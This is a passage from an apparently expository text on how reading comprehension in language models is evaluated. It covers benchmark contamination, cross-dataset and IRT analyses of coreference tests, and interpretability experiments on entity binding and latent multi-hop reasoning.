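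By this method, up to 40% of SQuAD is contaminated. But for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions, so the figure mostly measures how much of SQuAD's Wikipedia text is on the web. A model that has read a passage before has not necessarily seen the answers.

Estimates of how much of a common-sense test appears online or in training text vary widely. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found only 1.1% of WinoGrande online, probably because people wrote its sentences from scratch. *WinoWhat* cites earlier counts in which 58% of the original Winograd schemas appeared in one collection of training text and about 30% in another.

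Finding a test item in the training text does not show that it raised a model's score. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared the amount of contamination with the estimated gain in performance. It checked 13 datasets against the training text of the first Llama models and marked more than half the items as contaminated in 8 of them. With one exception, the larger models gained more from each percentage point of contamination, perhaps because they memorize more.

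When a model's training text is secret, researchers can check for contamination with likelihood tests, which use the probabilities that the model assigns to words. A model that has memorized an item should assign high probabilities even to the item's unusual words. Researchers can also test the order of the items. If a model assigns a benchmark a higher probability in its published order than in any of 99 random orders, the odds of that happening by luck are 1 in 100. These tests require access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold, and a stock phrase can receive a high probability even if the item was not in the training text.

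Another approach is to compare old items with ones the model cannot have seen. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, treats reworded questions as new ones. Two small models lost accuracy on reworded science questions, which he takes as a possible sign of memorization. But accuracy would also drop if the models were merely sensitive to wording, so this comparison needs a control.

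WinoWhat reworded 100 of the widely copied Winograd schemas and 100 WinoGrande test items, whose answers have never been public. Averaged over ten models, accuracy fell from 82% to 58% on the schemas and from 68% to 58% on the WinoGrande items. The drop on the WinoGrande items must come from something other than memorized answers, such as the change in scoring. The additional drop of about 14 points on the schemas could come from models having seen the originals before, or from word associations of the kind that WinoGrande's filter removed from its own items. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

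Memorization explains little of the drop in performance on reworded WinoGrande items, because models trained on a collection that contained none of the validation items still did worse on the reworded versions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided the risk of memorized items by using Wikipedia pages written after the models were trained.

### Invented languages

Testers can go further and ask for a kind of text that hardly exists. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages with rare or unknown features and asked language models to write in them, without giving any examples. A simple language of this kind might put every verb last and repeat a noun to show that someone owns it, so that "Maria lent her umbrella" becomes "Maria umbrella umbrella lent". Following ordinary English word patterns would produce the wrong answer,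 so a model has to use the meaning of the instructions.

The title refers to a popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words without regard to meaning. The team tested the strong form of this view, that superficial patterns such as which words tend to occur together explain everything these models do. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with reasoning before the answer, and Qwen without it.

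For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The team concludes that the models form abstractions based on meaning. But performance varied widely, and familiar word patterns still led the models to depart from the rules.

This is good evidence against the strong claim, because one clear success refutes "never", but it is much weaker evidence about what models usually do. Zimmerman and colleagues call it an existence proof and do not claim that the models understand as people do. They also warn that "benchmark success can come without construct validity", since one cannot tell from a plausible answer how the model produced it.

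## Comparing scores across datasets and models

Researchers can also compare a benchmark's scores with those from other datasets, without changing its items. If two datasets measure the same ability, they should rank systems similarly, and a system's score on one should help predict its score on the other. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Benchmark Agreement Testing, a method that compares rankings across leaderboards.

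When systems differ widely, agreement between two tests' rankings is weak evidence that the tests measure the same ability. A current chatbot will outscore BERT on almost any test, whether it covers pronouns or arithmetic. Disagreement is more informative. If one system clearly beats another on one pronoun test and clearly loses to it on a second, something besides a single shared ability must be affecting the scores.

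### Winograd schemas and ordinary pronouns

Winograd schemas are supposed to be harder than the pronouns in ordinary text, so a system that does well on schemas should also do well on the rest. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested this belief, which they call the "challenge set assumption". For any two systems A and B, a challenge set C and another dataset D for the same task, the assumption is:

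if score(A, C) > score(B, C), then score(A, D) > score(B, D)

They used 11 datasets, six with pronouns from existing texts and five of the Winograd type:

| Dataset | Type | Source of the items |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Natural | News, conversations and web text |
| OntoGUM | Natural | More varied texts, including web forums and video blogs |
| PreCo | Natural | English exams |
| ARRAU | Natural | News and spoken conversations |
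| GAP | Natural | Wikipedia |
| PDP | Natural | 80 pronoun problems from existing texts |
| WSC 273 | Winograd | The standard set of schemas |
| SuperGLUE WSC | Winograd | Items adapted from WSC 273 and PDP |
| DPR | Winograd | Similar sentences with looser rules about word associations |
| WinoGrande | Winograd | The items about people, with a pronoun in the blank |
| KnowRef-60K | Winograd | Internet forum text, altered by a program |

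To make the datasets comparable, Porada and Cheung turned every item into a choice between two candidates. For natural text, they took the sentence containing a pronoun and the two sentences before it. One candidate was the phrase the pronoun refers to, and the other referred to something else. In an example from PreCo, a wife hears her husband come home and hides her lover in the closet of "her" bedroom. The candidates are the wife and the lover, so a system can get the answer from gender alone, which Winograd schemas rule out by design.

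The assumption held when they compared language models with dcoref, an older system that applies hand-written rules. The language models generally did better on both types of dataset. It failed when they compared Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a specialist system fine-tuned on OntoNotes. Llama did better on every Winograd-type dataset except KnowRef, whose items come from real forum posts, while Maverick did better on natural text:

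| System | OntoGUM | PreCo | WSC 273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 90% | 94% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 88% | 82% |
| The two combined | 90% | 95% | 84% |

One possible explanation, which Porada and Cheung proposed but did not test, is that schemas suit the way language models learn. A model can solve a schema by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and choosing the more probable sentence, which is close to its pretraining task. This method can fail in ordinary text. In "Tom put on his coat", "his" usually refers to Tom, but "Tom put on Maria's coat" sounds more natural than "Tom put on Tom's coat".

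To test whether Llama was neglecting simple clues such as gender and number, the researchers added statements like "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to the prompt on ARRAU. Statements about gender raised accuracy from 86% to 87%, while those about number, type of entity or distance did not improve it. Adding the right answer instead raised accuracy to 99%. Llama could therefore use a statement in the prompt, but lacking these particular facts was not its main problem.

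Memorization is also unlikely to explain the pattern. Llama's training data may have included some of the original schemas, but the pattern also appeared on datasets with almost no known contamination.

The combined system uses Maverick's answer when Maverick links the pronoun to more than one other mention, and Llama's answer otherwise. This works well if specialists are better with the main characters of a text and prompted models are better with people mentioned only once or twice. But on the schemas, the combined system beat Llama by only two points, or about five sentences, which could be due to chance.

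Differences in training may explain much of the reversal. Maverick was trained on thousands of annotated documents of natural text, while Llama was given 32 examples. When Porada and Cheung fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on WinoGrande and DPR, the contrast between the two types of dataset grew. The paper's title also slightly overstates the result, since 82% is well below the human scores of 92% and above on the same schemas. The experiment covers only English, a fixed list of pronouns and a few existing prompts, and the researchers expect larger models to do better. Still, one clear reversal is enough to refute the general assumption.

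### Different rules for what counts as coreference

Two datasets can also give different results because their makers define the ability differently. Porada's 2025 thesis compares seven coreference datasets and finds that they follow different rules. One PreCo text mentions that melting permafrost can destroy trees, and then that trees fall into holes in the ground. PreCo's annotators link the two mentions of "trees". Annotators following OntoNotes' rules usually would not, because both mentions refer to trees in general. PreCo also links "he" and "the teacher" in "he is the teacher", but OntoNotes does not.

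Porada trained one version of LingMess on PreCo and another on OntoNotes, then tested both on PreCo. The version trained on PreCo scored 76.3 F1 and the one trained on OntoNotes scored 64.2. The gap was wider on general nouns like "trees" (70.5 and 12.0) and on phrases like "he is the teacher" (63.7 and 0.8). Much of the OntoNotes version's loss came from following the rules it had learned, so someone looking only at the overall scores might overestimate how poorly it handles coreference in new texts.

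Such rules can change which system ranks first. LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes version of LingMess on four of five datasets that neither had trained on, but lost on LitBank, a collection of English fiction, by 64.3 to 65.5. LitBank's annotators marked only phrases for certain kinds of things, such as people and places. LingMess tends to mark fewer phrases, which may have helped it on LitBank and hurt it on the other datasets.

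Better scores can also come from an underlying language model that the system's makers did not design. Porada rebuilt five coreference systems, using the same language model in each where possible. Most of the previous five years' improvement then disappeared, and the oldest design did best on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between language models and specialists on natural text. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report a competition on 27 datasets in 19 languages. Systems had to find every mention and group those that refer to the same thing, which is much harder than choosing between two candidates:

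| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best specialist system, seven models combined | 77.1 |
| Best fine-tuned language model, based on Gemma 3 27B | 74.3 |
| Organizers' simple baseline | 54.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted with a few examples | 46.2 |

A year earlier, the best language model had trailed the best specialist by 13 points. Fine-tuning seems to matter a great deal, because it teaches a model each dataset's rules and output format, while the prompted model saw at most three examples per dataset. The prompted model also did especially badly on omitted pronouns, which are common in languages like Spanish, where the verb often shows who is meant. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so its score is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

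Systems with nearly equal average scores can differ widely on individual datasets. Two teams fine-tuned language models, mainly the same version of Gemma, and averaged 74.3 and 73.8. On long excerpts from French novels, the first scored 80.2 and the second 60.5. The second team had processed those texts through a moving window to save computing time, which may be why its system lost track of characters.

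### Factor analysis and item response theory

With scores from many systems on many tests, researchers can look for a few underlying abilities that would explain the whole pattern. One method is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect the scores of many systems on many tests.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates.
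3. Find a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. Each test has a "loading" on each factor, which measures how closely its scores follow that factor.
4. Look at which tests load on a factor, and give it a name.

Suppose a single factor explains the scores on three tests, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 for two pronoun tests and 0.7 for a paraphrase test. The expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

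- The two pronoun tests: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- The first pronoun test and the paraphrase test: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- The second pronoun test and the paraphrase test: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If the pronoun tests actually correlate at 0.9, they share something that the general factor does not explain. It could be skill at coreference, an answer format or a shortcut, so the name in step 4 is the researcher's interpretation. With several factors, many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, and researchers usually choose one that is easy to interpret.

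Item response theory (IRT) works with single questions instead of total scores. It estimates the ability of each system and the properties of each question together, by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains a common version for multiple-choice questions:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

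Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The remaining number, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. For a question with four options and average difficulty (c = 0.25, b = 0), the formula gives:

| Discrimination | Weak system (θ = −2) | Average system (θ = 0) | Strong system (θ = 2) |
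|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 34% | 62.5% | 91% |
| a = 3 | 25% | 62.5% | 99.8% |

A right answer is better evidence of high ability when weak systems can only guess at the question. Under item response theory (IRT), two systems that each get three of five questions right can therefore receive different ability estimates. A question that strong systems fail more often than weak ones is worth checking, since its official answer may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies IRT to 20,986 questions and 114 models, and compares the results with labels that mark each question as correct, mislabelled or subjective.

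The formula assumes that every question depends on the same ability, θ. If coreference and common sense are separate abilities, θ mixes them. Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each system and how much each question depends on each ability.

### What a reading question measures in a bias test

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, is a multidimensional item response theory model fitted to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but Ai2 fitted the model without these labels. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning, and repeating it produced the same two.

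Scores on most benchmarks correlated with the ability they were meant to test. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, was an exception. Its scores correlated much more strongly with general reasoning than with safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model has to avoid assumptions about age and also keep track of which person is which. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor reading, and a developer who responded by training the model to be less biased might be fixing the wrong problem.

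A single benchmark could also measure more than one capability. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful requests followed the safety dimension, while scores on harmless requests, which test whether a model refuses too much, followed general reasoning. A single average would hide this difference.

The program's discovery of two dimensions is less impressive because the collection was made from two groups of benchmarks. Repeating the analysis shows that the result is stable for these data, but other benchmarks might produce different dimensions. None of the benchmarks Ai2 names is a dedicated reading-comprehension test, so the analysis could hardly have separated coreference from paraphrase. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which applies multidimensional IRT to a safety benchmark, makes the related point that the method can show one dimension is too few without showing what the others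 represent.

### One general factor or several reading abilities

Studies that include reading tests have mostly found that models scoring well on one test tend to score well on the others. Kearns describes two of these studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The comprehension factor covered HellaSwag, questions about facts, summarization and some logic, so it was much broader than reading. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.70. The factor model's statistical fit was below the usual standard, as one would expect with so few models.

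In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit a theory of human abilities to the test scores of 591 language models. The theory separates reading and writing from knowledge of particular subjects, but their data did not support this. They instead used one factor for both, plus a general factor that affected every test and explained about 66% of the variation in scores.

A general factor does not have to be a general ability. Among children aged five to twelve, vocabulary and running speed correlate because both increase with age, although nobody thinks that one skill produces both. Language models' scores on different benchmarks could correlate for a similar reason if larger models, trained on more text, get better at everything.

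Suppose a model's score on a coreference test is S + A and its score on a paraphrase test is S + B. S depends on the scale of training, while A and B are unrelated skills. If S varies three times as much as A or B across models (a variance of 3 against 1), the correlation between the tests is:

3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

If coreference and paraphrase scores are correlated only because both depend on training scale, the correlation is zero among models trained at the same scale. A researcher who looked only at models of different scales would find a strong general factor, even if each model used entirely different mechanisms for coreference and paraphrase.

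Kearns tried to deal with this problem using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and resolving pronouns. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some, but far from all, of the overlap. The rest might come from a general ability, or from factors that parameter count doesn't measure, such as the amount and quality of training text.

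Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", lets model size influence each ability and replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like the one in IRT. It produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first covered simple tasks like counting objects, the second sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third tasks with many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by model size.

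In his own results, however, a version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve must account for most of the difference. All three factors also still correlated with size.

The test of prediction was inconclusive too. Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted his model to the lower 80% of its scores and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods predicted scores on the pronoun task from the other tasks far better than size did. This is useful for forecasting but does not show whether the models have a separate ability to resolve pronouns.

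These studies therefore neither find separate reading abilities nor rule them out. A better study would include several tests of each ability, in different formats, and compare models of similar size and training. The models would also need to be reasonably independent, because many are versions of one another. The IRT audit of 114 models reduced this problem by leaving out pairs whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

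### Predicting performance in use

Most users care more about whether a model's scores predict how well it will do their work than about its factors. Answering questions about the news is one common use that involves reading real documents. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to such questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which was a serious problem in 31% of answers, for example when the cited article did not support a claim. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

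The assistants had to search for articles as well as read them, so an answer could be wrong because the search returned an old article. The study did not repeat the questions with the right articles supplied, which would have separated search errors from reading errors. The products have also changed since the test in spring 2025. Even so, models of that generation scored close to the maximum on many classic reading benchmarks, which supplied a passage known to contain the answer.

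## Evidence from inside the models

Two systems can give the same answers by different processes, only one of which may work on new texts. A system that always picks the first object mentioned would correctly identify what Maria hung by the stove in the umbrella passage, but it would fail on a story in which Tom returns something mentioned later. Testers can expose such shortcuts by altering items, but they can't try every alteration, so some researchers examine what happens inside the model.

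A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components process each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

### Probing and intervention

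In probing, researchers collect a model's activations on many texts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as which person a pronoun refers to. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A probe can also succeed by using a shortcut. In the umbrella passage, it could name Tom as the antecedent of "he" just by detecting which name is a man's.

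In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. Suppose they find activations that seem to link "it" to the umbrella, and replace them with ones that link "it" to the coat. If the model now answers "the coat", the original link probably helped produce the original answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe's success, which shows only a correlation. Because any large change might disrupt a model, researchers also try changes of the same size that should have no effect.

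### How models keep track of what belongs together

Suppose a passage says that Tom comes back with a dripping coat and dry hair. To answer "What was dry?", a model has to link "dry" to "hair" and "dripping" to "coat", not just register that the passage mentions a coat, hair, wetness and dryness. Researchers call this linking binding.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding with very simple texts. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The paper proposes that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal label, called a "binding ID". Alice and France would share label 0, and Bob and Thailand would share label 1. To answer, the model would find the country with Bob's label.

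They tested this on a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When they replaced the activations for France with those for a country from another text, the model answered as if Alice lived in that country's capital. When they altered the codes that represent each token's position, so that the two people or the two countries traded places, the answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply matching people and countries by their positions in the text.

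The most direct test was to swap the labels and leave everything else alone. Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the activations for a country are the sum of a part for the country and a part for its label:

activations(Thailand, label 1) = content(Thailand) + label 1

Averaged over many texts, the difference between the second country's activations and the first's leaves only the difference between the labels. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their labels. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original text:

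| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random change of the same size to the countries | 98% | 100% |

If the model uses the labels, swapping them on one side should reverse its answers, and swapping them on both sides should restore the original answers. Both predictions held almost perfectly, and random changes had practically no effect.

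Labels from one kind of text also worked in others, though less well. With three people and three countries, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with labels from the same task, 71% with labels from texts about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the pairs in another way. Even if the mechanism is common, a model may not use it on a particular benchmark.

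*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the activations also encode the order in which people and things appear, and that changing this encoding changes what the model binds together. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because a label can mean "second in the list" regardless of where the second item appears in the text.

### When the link becomes unreliable

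A label for "second in the list" works well with two pairs, but a story can have dozens of people and objects. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines how models retrieve a linked item from longer lists. The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ran all ten tasks on two of them.

In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the model while it processed the first. The new answer depends on what those activations contain:

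- **A position.** Ann came second in the other text, so the model should give the second item here, "jam".
- **The name in the question.** The model should look up Ann here and answer "ale".
- **A pointer to the answer.** The other answer was "pie", so the model should find "pie" here and give that.

The models used a mixture of all three signals. When the text contained 20 groups of items, position dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behaviour for the middle groups. There, the position signal was blurred and often led the model to a neighbouring group. The other two signals were sharper and helped it find the right item.

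To check this account, the researchers wrote a formula that combines the three signals and fitted it to the small model's behaviour. Its predictions scored an average of 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A formula in which the model relies only on an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, looking up the name in the question had less influence, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this might explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. However, this result comes from one model with 2 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the filler so that nothing in it needed tracking. A novel would also introduce other people and objects,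 which could make the problem worse or give the model more clues.

### Two steps without writing anything down

A multi-hop question requires a linking entity. In one HotpotQA question that asks for a basketball player's team, the linking entity is the player. If a model answers without writing out its reasoning, its output doesn't show whether it identified that entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this step inside LLaMA 2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the linking entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

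For the first step, they converted the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into word probabilities, as if the model had to continue from there, and noted the probability of the singer's name. They then checked whether it was higher than with a different song, such as "Thriller". For the second step, they intervened. They nudged the activations towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each effect appeared, at the layer where it was most common:

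| Step | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the linking entity | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Uses it for the answer | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. A benchmark score could not have revealed this.

The smallest model showed both effects in 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the two steps were independent, the expected figure would be about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%, so the combined result adds little to the separate ones. The averages hide large differences between question types. In the largest model, both effects appeared in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. The method counts any change in the right direction, however small, and does not check whether the model's answer was correct. Yang and colleagues note that they tested only one possible route, so they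 may have underestimated what the models can do.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced in much more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered a single question. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

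The team built a stand-in for the model from "features", components that often correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. In the stand-in, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The team then tested this account on the real model by suppressing the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

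This is strong evidence that the model's answer depended on an intermediate step. The trace also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The earlier accuracy formula assumes that a system solves each item either by the ability or by a shortcut, but here both contributed to a single answer.

The example also shows the method at its best. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their cases as existence proofs. The stand-in also takes the model's attention patterns as given rather than explaining them. This omission matters for reading because attention carries information from one word to another, such as from "umbrella" to "it".

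A model may have often seen Dallas and Austin together in training, so some researchers teach models invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts learned separately. They could combine two facts when one was real, or when both were in the prompt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the failure to the second step. Models that knew both facts could combine them reliably if the second step resembled those in their training, but otherwise failed.

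The steps may not happen in the expected order. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a later entity in the chain is often easier to read from a model's activations than an earlier one, even in the first layers. In the Dallas question, Austin would be readable before Texas. The paper's results suggest that this early information can bias the choice of answer, though it may not alter the reasoning.

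### How many steps current models manage

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation it can do before it outputs a token. A longer calculation has to pass through text that the model writes, often called its chain of thought. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on how long a calculation Google's Gemma 3 models can do without writing such text. The models' design sets these bounds, and a trained model may fall far short of them.

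Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. They measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. GPT-5.5 solved half of the tasks that take people about three minutes, and the task length at which frontier models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the human times are estimates by another language model.

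*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a large jump for Astra on the same set of tasks. It puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra gets nearly everything right and the set has few harder tasks. The gains were especially clear on tasks that require sequential steps, including chains of look-ups. In informal tests with newly written questions, Astra sometimes followed chains of four or five facts and answered in a single word. The older findings about two-step questions are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

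These tests score a model's answers, not its internal computation. If a model answers correctly without writing out its steps, it either took them internally or skipped some of them, as the one-paragraph model did on HotpotQA.

### From stored facts to passages

The questions about Stevie Wonder and Dallas draw on facts that a model learned in training and stored in its parameters. In a reading test, the facts are in the passage, and the model has to link them in its activations as it reads. A model could be good at recalling that Dallas is in Texas but bad at keeping track of who has Maria's umbrella, or the reverse. HotpotQA and MuSiQue can test a mixture of recall and reading, because a model may have learned some of the facts in training.

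*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to reading, using two-step questions whose facts are all in the text. For example, a text might say that Ann was born in 1950, Ben in 1962 and Cal in 1971, and that Dora was born in the same year as Ben, Eve in the same year as Cal, and Finn in the same year as Ann. The model then has to say when Dora was born without writing down "Ben". Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat chance (33.3%). The largest had a slight advantage, which mostly disappeared when the text included 500 tokens of background.

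GPT-4o and Llama 3 could combine invented facts in a prompt, so this failure is not general. Commercial models usually train on far more text, and according to the paper, larger models with more training may do better. Current assistants can also write the intermediate answer, "Ben", before the final one, which splits a two-step question into two easy ones.

The binding experiments apply more directly to reading comprehension, since their facts are also in the text. But their sentences name every person and state every link, so there are no pronouns to resolve. The experiments explain how a model might keep "dripping" with "coat", but not how it would decide that "it" is the umbrella.

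An internal test of a reading benchmark would have to change a model's activations while it answers the benchmark's own items. Researchers could look for the activations that link "it" to the umbrella, swap in a link to the coat, and count the items on which the answer changes to match. That count would help to separate answers that depend on coreference from answers that depend on a shortcut. The test could also reveal an ability that the benchmark score misses, if a model makes the right link but goes wrong at a later step. None of the experiments described here did this with a reading benchmark. Most of them used open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. Testing a hosted model like GPT-6 Astra this way would usually require the developer's cooperation.
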